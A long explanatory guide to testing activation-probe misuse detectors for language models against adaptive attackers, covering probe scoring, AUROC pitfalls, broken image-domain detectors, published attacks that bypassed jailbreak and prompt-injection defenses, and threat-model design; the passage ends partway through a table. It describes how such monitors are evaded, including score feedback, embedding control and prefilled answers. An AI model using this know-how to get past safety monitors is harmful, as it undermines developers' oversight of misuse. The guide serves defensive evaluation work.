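# How to test activation-based misuse detectors against adaptive attackers

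## What an activation-based misuse detector is and how it is scored

An activation-based misuse detector is a classifier that scores a conversation with a language model using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. A high score indicates that the user may be seeking harmful help, such as instructions for a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Developers already train their models to refuse such requests, but some users get past that training with jailbreaks, inputs that get the model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Companies therefore add monitors that run alongside the model, and several of these monitors now use the model's internal computations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) studies detectors for cyber misuse and reports that Google DeepMind has since deployed such detectors in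 the public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that includes a detector of this kind and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From a request to a decision

Suppose a user types "Kill this process", a routine way to ask how to stop a computer program. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (for simplicity, one token per word here). The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token, based on that token and those before it. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers per token at each one, so a three-word request produces almost two million numbers.

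A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear, and it turns an activation h into a score s between 0 and 1:

s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The term w · h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Developers train the probe on labelled examples, adjusting w and b until harmful examples score near 1 and benign ones near 0. This training doesn't change the language model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts for training, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons.

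The invented activations below have only three numbers each, so the arithmetic fits on one line. Let w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5.

| Token | Activation h | w · h + b | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | (2, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| this | (0, 1, 0) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| process | (−1, 1, 0) | −3.0 | 0.05 |

For "Kill" the sum is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 3.0. The detector must then pool its three scores into one. Averaging the sums gives −0.5, which σ turns into 0.38. Taking the maximum gives 0.95. A third method is a moving average that weights each new token's score and the running average so far equally. Its highest value here is 0.48. The detector flags a request if the pooled score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the maximum rule wrongly flags this harmless question, while the other two methods let it through.

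The best pooling rule depends on the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules on conversations that might lead to serious real-world harm. The plain average and two weighted averages did well, while a probe on the last token alone consistently did badly. On long prompts, the plain average dilutes the signal from a few dangerous sentences with thousands of harmless tokens. In the bioweapons study by Cunningham and colleagues, the averaging probe performed worse than the smallest separate classifier tested, and the moving average recovered much of the lost performance. Kramár and colleagues had the same problem and used the score of the highest-scoring token instead.

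Designers also choose which layers a probe uses. McKenzie's group used only layer 31 of 80, which they picked by cross-validation on their training data. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* takes the concatenated activations from all layers, and it performed worse with fewer layers.

Once the score passes the threshold, the system can block the conversation or escalate it to a slower, more accurate check. In Anthropic's system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the classifier's output with the probe's score. When Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system marked 0.05% for refusal. Kramár's group uses two thresholds. Their system accepts requests that score below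 the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as harmful, and sends the rest to a language model.

### What detectors learn from and which text they cover

The probe in the example is supervised, because its developers trained it on labelled cases of harmful and benign use. An anomaly detector needs only benign cases. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, which fits a many-dimensional bell curve to the activations of ordinary requests and gives a high score to activations that are improbable under it. A supervised probe may miss harm that looks unlike its training examples. An anomaly detector can in principle catch a kind of harm that nobody thought to include in a training set, but it can also flag a harmless request simply for being odd.

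Some probes take sparse autoencoder features as input instead of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, many of which a person can recognise and name (for instance, "mentions a contagious pathogen"). *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, compared bioweapons classifiers trained on such features with classifiers trained on raw activations. The two performed about equally well overall. The feature classifiers did better on prompts in other languages and encodings (0.96 against 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect), and in some tests slightly worse on prompts written by people. The main advantage of features is that a developer can inspect them. Bricken's group found one feature that was unrelated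 to danger but counted towards a "harmless" verdict, and traced it to an accidental pattern in the synthetic training data. A raw-activation probe may well learn the same pattern, but it would be much harder to detect.

All of these detectors can work on either the prompt or the answer. A prompt-reading detector uses only the activations from the user's input, so it can act before the model generates anything. Cunningham and Peng's team chose this design partly because the vast majority of tokens that a deployed model processes are input. An answer-reading detector uses the activations from the answer as the model generates it, and can stop the model partway. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is of this second kind, but it also uses the prompt as context, because some answers look harmless without the user's request.

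Training a probe to read answers is difficult because the label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token, including the harmless opening of an exchange that later turns harmful. Cunningham and Wei's team therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single spike would not get an exchange flagged.

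A detector's score can depend considerably on whether it is applied to the prompt or the answer. Bailey and colleagues tested linear probes on a set of known jailbreaks, none of them designed with the detectors in mind. With thresholds that flagged at most 1% of benign cases, a probe on the prompt caught 84% of the jailbreaks on average, and a probe on the answer caught 95%.

### Recall, false positive rate and AUROC

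To score a detector, an evaluator runs it on cases whose true labels are known and counts four outcomes. This invented test has 200 harmful and 10,000 benign conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Benign | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 160 / 200 = 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, here 100 / 10,000 = 1%. Both rates depend on the threshold. If the developer lowers it, each rate rises or stays the same.

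At a false positive rate of 1%, a service with a million benign conversations a day would flag 10,000 of them. Many evaluators therefore fix the false positive rate at 1% or less and measure recall at that rate. The threshold must also suit the traffic the detector will monitor. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sounded harmful, in the way "Kill this process" does.

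The most common summary metric, AUROC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance.

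Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, it is a poor measure of performance at the strict thresholds a developer would use. For example, two hypothetical detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A scores 80% of harmful cases above every benign case and the other 20% above three quarters of the benign cases, so its AUROC is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95. Detector B scores every harmful case above 95% of the benign cases and below the remaining 5%, which also gives 0.95. If each detector's threshold is set so that 1% of benign cases score above it, A catches 80% of the harmful cases and B catches none, because B scores every harmful case below the top 5% of benign cases.

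Real detectors show milder versions of this. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, built three monitors for McKenzie's data: one from the words of the text, one from activations and one from both. Gao chose each threshold on separate data to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%, and the actual rates on the test set were below 5%.

| Monitor | AUROC | False positive rate on test | Recall |
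|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% |
| Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% |

Slight differences in false positive rate explain some of the gap in detection rate between the first two rows, but they cannot explain the gap between the last two, where the combined monitor had a lower false positive rate and a detection rate 14 percentage points higher.

In another of Gao's tests, the monitor had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in its data. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the chosen threshold. These two results are less directly comparable, because the AUROC was based on single runs and the recall on cases of up to ten runs each.

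Cunningham and Peng's team responded to the same weakness by computing the area under the curve only for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. They used a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% has the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

### Why developers want them

The main reason is that a probe adds little computation. The model must compute its activations anyway to produce an answer, and the probe adds only a weighted sum. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, with one multiplication and one addition for each activation value. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. Their estimate assumes 46 layers with 4,096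 activation values each. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers with 5,376 values each for the same model, which would raise the probe's total to about 667,000 operations, but the classifier would still need about 12,000 times as many.

This saves a lot of computation for a company that monitors every conversation. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system, including its second stage, adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the earlier system built from separate classifiers. The saving depends on access to the activations of the model that is answering. A developer who had to run a large model solely to supply activations to a probe would lose the saving.

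Detectors that use little compute are not necessarily the most accurate. McKenzie's best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models doing the same job. At a 1% false positive rate, however, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie's group therefore recommends probes as a first filter, where a false alarm leads to a second check and the user never notices.

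Attackers have good reason to look for requests that the first filter lets through, because the stronger check behind it never runs on them. Cunningham and colleagues raise this danger in the bioweapons study and acknowledge that they had not tried adaptive attacks, which someone designs after learning how the defense works. Good scores on familiar data are weak evidence that a detector will withstand such attacks, since even rewording the prompts can make it miss harmful requests. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), activation monitors reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on prompts like those in their training data. On reworded prompts, one monitor, Latent Guard, caught 23% of the harmful ones, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false positive rate.

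## What makes an attack adaptive, and what broken image defenses taught

Simply rewording harmful prompts got most of them past Latent Guard, and this required no knowledge of the detector. Adaptive attacks go further by using knowledge of the detector to evade it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model. A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted actions.

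The first condition concerns timing. A misuse detector is completely specified once the developer has fixed the layers it reads, its trained weights, its pooling rule, its threshold and what happens after a flag. Until the threshold is fixed, for instance, nobody can design a request to score just below it. The second condition is that the attack responds to these details, though the attacker doesn't have to know all of them. If the threat model keeps the probe's weights secret, an attacker who exploits everything else is still adaptive. The third condition prevents evaluators from adding restrictions their claim doesn't include, such as allowing the attacker only one published method.

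Athalye and colleagues require a new adaptive attack whenever the developer changes the defense after a test, and the attack must take the change into account. They compare this final attack to scoring a model on test data. The rule matters for probes because they are easy to retrain. Suppose a team attacks its own probe, adds the successful attacks to the training data and trains the probe again. If the new probe flags all of those attacks, the team has shown only that the probe learned them, because nobody has yet attacked the new version.

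### Tests that fall short of the definition

The most common substitute for an adaptive attack is a static attack set, a fixed collection of attacks made without reference to the defense under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticises the now common practice of testing language-model defenses on published collections of jailbreaks. These prompts worked against some earlier model when they were published.

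Another substitute is the transferred attack, which an evaluator develops on one model and then tries on another. Its success depends on how similar the two models are. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that two networks with the same architecture can still differ greatly inside if their training started from different random values. In their experience, even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time. So if a developer claims that a defense withstands half of all attacks, the failure of a transferred attack is almost no evidence for the claim.

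A transferred attack can still be adaptive. If the attacker knows how the developer built the detector but cannot inspect the trained version, the attacker can train a copy, design an attack against the copy and use it on the original. This attack is adaptive because it uses everything the attacker knows under the threat model, unlike an old attack designed for an unrelated model.

The hardest case to recognise is an automated search program that an evaluator runs unmodified. The program interacts with the defended system and produces new inputs after the defense exists, so the test meets the condition on timing. But the program isn't designed for that particular defense. For example, it may measure its progress only by the model's answers and ignore the detector. Nasr's group found that researchers who tested language-model defenses with automated searches typically used a general-purpose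 program in this way.

### Why static scores overstate robustness

Static tests are not enough to show that a detector is robust, because attackers choose what to send after the developer releases it. They can see which requests fail and change the next one. The people who wrote the attacks in a static set had no such chance, so their attacks exploit the detector's weaknesses only by luck. A claim of robustness covers the strongest attack that the threat model permits, since a determined attacker will look for it, but a static score only measures how the detector performs against past attacks.

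The same argument can be put in symbols. Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits and S the attacks in the static set. For each attack a, let D(a) be the share of harmful requests that the defense stops when the attacker uses a. The defense is only as robust as its lowest value of D(a). If every attack in S is also in A, then

min D(a) over A ≤ min D(a) over S

The static score is thus an upper limit. A defense that stops 95% of requests under every attack in the set may stop anywhere from 0% to 95% under the strongest permitted attack. A low score is more informative, because attackers can reuse the old attacks that beat the defense.

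Even with a fixed set of attacks, the measured success rate depends on how the results are combined. Athalye's group recommends running many attacks and scoring each input by the attack that does best on it. Suppose attack X gets 30 of 100 harmful requests past the defense and attack Y gets a different 30 past it. Each attack has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60 requests.

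A developer may object that most attackers are not experts and paste in jailbreaks they found online, so a detector that stops those will prevent much attempted misuse. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They bypassed every detector they tested, but still consider detectors useful against some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

The objection shows that such a detector has value, but the number of experts is a poor guide to the risk, because a jailbreak is text that one skilled person can write and thousands of unskilled people can copy. For some harms, such as biological weapons, one successful attack could also matter more than many failed ones.

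A static test can support a narrower claim, such as this one with invented numbers: "At a threshold that flagged 1% of benign conversations, the detector flagged 95% of 500 jailbreaks collected before March 2026, none of them designed against it." This predicts how the detector will perform against people who reuse those jailbreaks, provided the collection resembles what they send. The prediction no longer holds once they switch to something else. Bailey and colleagues' results on known jailbreaks support a claim of this kind.

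### Ten detectors for altered images

Researchers working on image classifiers had this dispute first. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2017 nobody had found a way to make classifiers label such images reliably, and several groups tried to detect and reject them instead.

These detectors looked for signs of tampering, whereas a misuse detector looks for harmful content. The attacker's problem is similar in both cases, because the same input must get the wanted output from the main model and pass the detector.

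In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of objects such as aeroplanes and trucks). They tested each detector against up to three types of attacker. One did not know that the detector existed, another knew how the developers had trained it but did not have the trained detector, and a third knew everything about it.

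All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. Five provided no extra robustness, three provided a little, and two made attacks noticeably harder only on simple images. Six of the ten were also much less effective than their developers believed against a strong general attack by someone who knew nothing about them. This weakens the objection about unsophisticated attackers.

Three of the detectors read the classifier's hidden layers, which makes them the closest precursors of today's probes. One was a small neural network attached to an inner layer. It caught 99% of the simple attacks its developers used. When an attacker unaware of the detector used a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered images. The fully informed attacker defeated it completely. The alterations had to be 34% larger on average than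 without the detector, but they were still invisible.

Another hidden-layer detector chained linear classifiers, each reading a different layer, and rejected an image if any of them did. Its developers had reported that the first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Against the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, that classifier caught 56% of attacks and wrongly flagged 40% of unaltered images. False positives accumulated along the chain, so the full detector rejected 98% of unaltered images.

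The third resembled the anomaly detectors described earlier, because it measured how typical an image's activations were for its class. It could not work on CIFAR-10, because the altered image scored as more typical than the original in 80% of cases. It caught the unaware attacker on handwritten digits, but the informed attacker got past it there with changes large enough for people to begin to notice.

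Some detectors appeared to work because of quirks in the data. One separated altered digits from natural ones very well, but Carlini and Wagner found that it relied on the image's border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST and which the attacks had changed slightly. The difference between altered and natural images disappeared on CIFAR-10. Bricken's group had a similar problem with their synthetic training data.

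The most resistant detector, which relied on randomness, shows how easily an evaluator can stop too soon. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They worked out why that attack had failed and redesigned it, and the new version succeeded 98% of the time. If they had published after the first attempt, the detector would have appeared fairly strong even under an adaptive test.

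### Defenses that had passed adaptive tests

In the next large re-evaluation, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, whose designers claimed they could withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven of them interfered with the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Most automated attacks on images use the gradient to search for adversarial examples. These seven defenses made the gradient useless for that search, sometimes by accident, but the adversarial examples still existed. Athalye's group adapted its attacks to each defense and defeated six completely and one partially.

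In one case the developers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". The classifier's accuracy was 32.8% under their own strongest attack and 0% under the new one. Another of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples. Its creators did not offer it as a defense, but they argued that it was hard to evade because their own adaptive attack had failed. Athalye's group evaded it with an attack that did not take the detector into account.

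Two of the nine defenses performed consistently with their developers' claims. Both used classifiers trained on adversarial examples, and the new attacks reduced their accuracies to 47% and 15%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested this way, and got past every one. They chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for all defenses of the period. But they reported every defense they selected, and their attacks required no new techniques.

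The earlier tests had failed for several reasons. Many developers reused an attack that had been adapted to a previous defense and had defeated it, without considering how their own defense differed. Some left part of the defense out of the attack. Others optimized for an objective that did not match a successful attack, so even a perfect search would have produced an input that failed. Some also stopped their searches early or relied on a single search method.

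A reasonable attempt at an adaptive attack can still fail. The Odds are Odd describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores change. The paper reported a detection rate of 71.4% in a test with an attack that allowed for the noise. However, that attack made the classifier unusually confident, which the detector picked up on. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack without this side effect, and the detection rate dropped to 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector flagged unaltered images.

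For another defense, k-Winners Take All, the developers relied on transferred attacks, which they considered the strongest test available without gradients. They claimed 50.0% accuracy for their best version, but its accuracy under a direct attack was 0.16%.

Tramèr's group suspect that earlier papers on breaking defenses were partly responsible, because they usually described only the final attack. Readers could copy it but could not learn how someone had found it or which attempts had failed. The group therefore described their whole process for each defense. They concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses.

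### From robust detection to robust classification

Many of the detector claims should have looked suspicious before anyone attacked the detectors. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier, which researchers already knew was very hard to build.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can either label an image or reject it. It is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Distance measures how much the pixels have changed.

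Now suppose that such a detector exists and that an attacker changes x into a new image x̂, at a distance of at most ε/2. The following procedure recovers the correct label without access to x:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. Call this image x′ and use its label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The label is also correct. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

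d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so it labels x′ correctly. A detector robust at distance ε therefore yields a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

The second step requires searching too many images for any computer to carry it out in practice. Tramèr uses the result to check whether claims are plausible. He argues that nobody knows how to use unlimited computation to make a classifier robust, so a claim that implies a far better classifier deserves suspicion even if that classifier would be impossibly slow.

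Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detection defenses. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The developers of one CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that size. His main explanation is that most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks.

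The check also revealed a weak adaptive test. One MNIST detector had good reported results against changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes this large could replace one digit with another, and no detector can do better than chance against that, so the attack in the test must have been far from the strongest possible.

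The theorem covers only some attacks on text. Its proof works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of words a person must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The theorem therefore applies to attackers who may change only a few words of a given request, but a real jailbreaker can write an entirely new request.

The proof also assumes that every altered version within the given distance should get the same label as the original. This is reasonable for tiny changes to pixels, but in text, changing the last word of "Kill this process" can turn a computing question into a threat, so the correct label changes.

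A misuse probe also usually has no separate option to reject an input as tampered with. It sorts requests into harmful and benign, so it is already a classifier in Tramèr's sense, and its developer faces the problem of robust classification without needing the theorem to show it. For text, the useful part of Tramèr's argument is therefore the habit of asking what else would have to be true if a robustness claim were correct.

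### Twelve language-model defenses

Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models in October 2025. They attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. The team used automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work against each defense. Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the twelve defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

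The team tested seven of the defenses with the same models on up to 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office and travel tasks. The table compares the benchmark's standard attack, which is static, with the team's automated adaptive search. The last column gives the benchmark's utility score, which measures how well the agent does its ordinary work.

| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
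|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with any defense or with none, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios when there was no defense. A developer who tested only the static attack on this model could have reported a perfect score for a defense that did nothing.

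PIGuard was the most resistant of the four detectors, cutting the attack success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini. But it also lowered Gemini's utility score from 74% to 39%, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that any of the detectors' resistance would remain once developers had tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate. PromptGuard had little effect on either ordinary work or the attacks. The figures for Protect AI are not strictly comparable, because the team had to leave out some scenarios.

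The lower success rates on GPT-5 Mini appear to come largely from the model itself, since they are also lower without a defense. Nasr's group believes a larger search would raise the rates but did not show this.

Tests of MELON on another model, Llama-3.3-70B, show how much of the attack's success came from searching and how much from knowing the defense. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense, and 95% of the time when the team gave it full knowledge of how MELON works.

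Human attackers did even better. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Still, the result fits the earlier conclusion of Tramèr's group that adaptive testing needs people.

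### How far the result extends to probes

None of the twelve defenses is known to be a probe on the activations of the model it protects. Three of the four detectors are separate text classifiers, and Google has not published how the fourth, Model Armor, works. The remaining defenses add instructions to the prompt, train the model to resist attacks or check its behaviour for signs of tampering.

Circuit Breakers comes closest. Bailey's group describe it as training the model's internal representations to make the model more robust, and distinguish it from monitoring. Nasr's team reached a 100% success rate against it on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. This shows that a defense that operates on activations can fail, but it does not measure how well a detector reads them.

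Probes may be harder to evade than text filters. A separate filter may misclassify a request that the main model processes correctly, and an attacker can exploit the difference. A probe monitors the computations that produce the answer. If harmful answers always required one recognisable pattern of activations, an attacker could not remove the pattern without losing the answer.

Past results give little support to this hope. The hidden-layer detectors of 2017 also used the internal computations of the classifier they protected, and attackers who knew about the detectors evaded them. In December 2024, Bailey and colleagues found that probes that caught standard jailbreaks failed against attacks designed to evade the probes.

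The success rates in Nasr's study are nevertheless a poor estimate of how often attackers would get past a deployed probe. The team's search received a verdict and confidence score from each of the four detectors after every attempt. A company that runs a probe inside its own service can keep the score private, and an attacker would then have much less information to guide the search.

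## Stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and access

An attack's success rate means little until the evaluator states what the attacker wanted and what they had to work with, including whether they could see the probe's score. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat this statement, the threat model, as part of the defense itself. They require it to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. If the defense is meant for security, the threat model must also describe a realistic attacker.

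Their reason is that a robustness claim must be open to refutation. Without a threat model, a developer can dismiss any successful attack as unfair. Without limits on the attacker, every claim is trivially false, because an attacker who can edit the service's code can switch the probe off. The limits also apply to researchers who attack the defense. Carlini and Athalye's group consider attacks outside the stated limits useful research, but don't count them as breaks, because the developer never claimed the defense would withstand them.

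For a misuse detector, it helps to divide the attacker's capabilities into the inputs they may send and the feedback they get after each attempt.

### What the attacker wants

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that tracks how a prompt's activations change from layer to layer. The paper's attacker wants to jailbreak the model while evading detection, the same two-part task that attackers faced with the image detectors.

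The goal must also specify whether the attacker needs an answer to one question or a method that works on many. Let s(a, q) be 1 if method a gets an unflagged harmful answer to question q, and 0 otherwise. The two goals lead to different success rates:

P = average over q of [max over a of s(a, q)]

U = max over a of [average over q of s(a, q)]

P is the percentage of questions the attacker gets answered when they can use the best method for each question, and U is the percentage they get answered using their best single method throughout. U can never exceed P, because no single method can beat the best method for each question. For example, if an attacker gets answers to eight of ten questions by writing a new input for each, and their best single method works on three, P is 80% and U is 30%.

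A universal jailbreak is a method that works across many questions, and the evaluator has to define "many". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the questions in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Under that rule, there is no universal jailbreak against the invented detector, although the attacker gets answers to 80% of the questions.

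U is a better measure of the danger from a jailbreak that spreads widely, while P is better for a skilled, patient attacker who needs only a few answers. Evidence on one goal can mislead about the other. Bailey and colleagues limited the attacker to text and could partly evade probes with inputs designed for individual requests, but they found no single text that worked across requests.

Describing the person behind the goal also helps. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, argues that evaluators should specify whom they are modelling so that others can examine their assumptions. A novice who wants complete instructions may send different requests from a programmer who needs one missing function, and the programmer is better able to spot a wrong answer.

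### What the attacker knows, sees and may send

An attacker may know only that a detector exists, or may also know the probe's design, meaning the layers it reads, its pooling rule and how it was trained. A better-informed attacker may also have the training data, the trained weights or the threshold. They could use the training data to see which topics and languages the developer covered. With both the weights and the model, they could calculate scores, and with the threshold they would know how low a score must be to avoid being flagged.

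Anthropic has published the main design choices of its probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so a threat model that assumes attackers don't know them would be unrealistic.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues see no justification for testing a defense only against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors, but only to show that some of the detectors failed even then. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues report that the two regret not making this clear, and they ask others to stop citing the study to justify such tests.

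Feedback is what the attacker learns from each attempt. The earlier probe gave "Kill this process" a score of 0.95 under the maximum rule, with a threshold of 0.8. If the user rewords the question and the score drops to 0.85, the service blocks both versions. A user who sees the scores learns that the new wording is closer to passing, while one who sees only the blocks learns that both failed. If the service answers both questions and flags them silently, the user learns nothing until someone closes the account.

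Gradients give an attacker more feedback than scores because they show how much a small change in each component of the activation h would raise or lower the score. For a linear probe, the gradient of the score s with respect to h is s(1 − s)w. For the token "Kill", this is about (0.07, −0.05, 0.02).

The inputs an attacker can use depend on the product. In a chat window, the attacker can type messages over several turns. Services for programmers may also let the customer write the system prompt (standing instructions that the model trusts more than ordinary messages), supply invented earlier turns, return results from software tools, or prefill (write the opening words of) the answer. Timm and colleagues list the system prompt, earlier turns, the main request, tool results and follow-up messages as separate places where an attacker can act, so testing a detector only on single typed messages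 leaves the others untested.

Embeddings that the attacker sets directly are the most powerful inputs considered here. An embedding is the vector that the model converts each token into before the first layer. Someone who types text can use only the fixed vectors for tokens in the model's vocabulary, while someone who runs the model on their own computer can replace these with any numbers, including vectors that correspond to no text.

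An evaluator should enforce these limits as well as state them. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one way to do this for an automated prompt-injection attacker. The attacker may alter a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files, and may query the target a limited number of times. The test program usually puts each attack in a position chosen beforehand, so the attacker cannot exceed its permissions. For a hosted probe, the test program would similarly accept only what a customer could send and return only what a customer would see.

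### Access to the model and access to the detector

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access to the system under attack:

- White-box access gives the attacker the model's architecture and weights, its internal states and its gradients.
- Black-box access with logits lets the attacker send any input and see the scores or probabilities that the model gives to each possible output.
- Black-box access with generation only lets the attacker send any input and see the final text or verdict.

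These names are convenient but not standard. Athalye and colleagues complained in 2018 that researchers used words such as "white-box" and "grey-box" for slightly different threat models. Usage still varies. Bailey's group used "grey-box" for an attacker who receives the model's output probabilities and the probe's output, while Nasr's group would call the same access to the model black-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, calls for a shared set of terms. Until one exists, an evaluator should list what the attacker receives.

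A single label is also too coarse for a misuse detector, because the attacker may have different access to the model and to the detector. The table lists the two kinds of access separately for five published tests.

| Test | Access to the model | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights and gradients | Full |
| Bailey and colleagues, embeddings | Weights and gradients | Full |
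| Bailey and colleagues, text | Output probabilities | Score |
| Nasr and colleagues, separate detectors | Queries without gradients | Score and verdict |
| Timm and colleagues, hosted services | Queries only | No feedback used, because the attacks were static |

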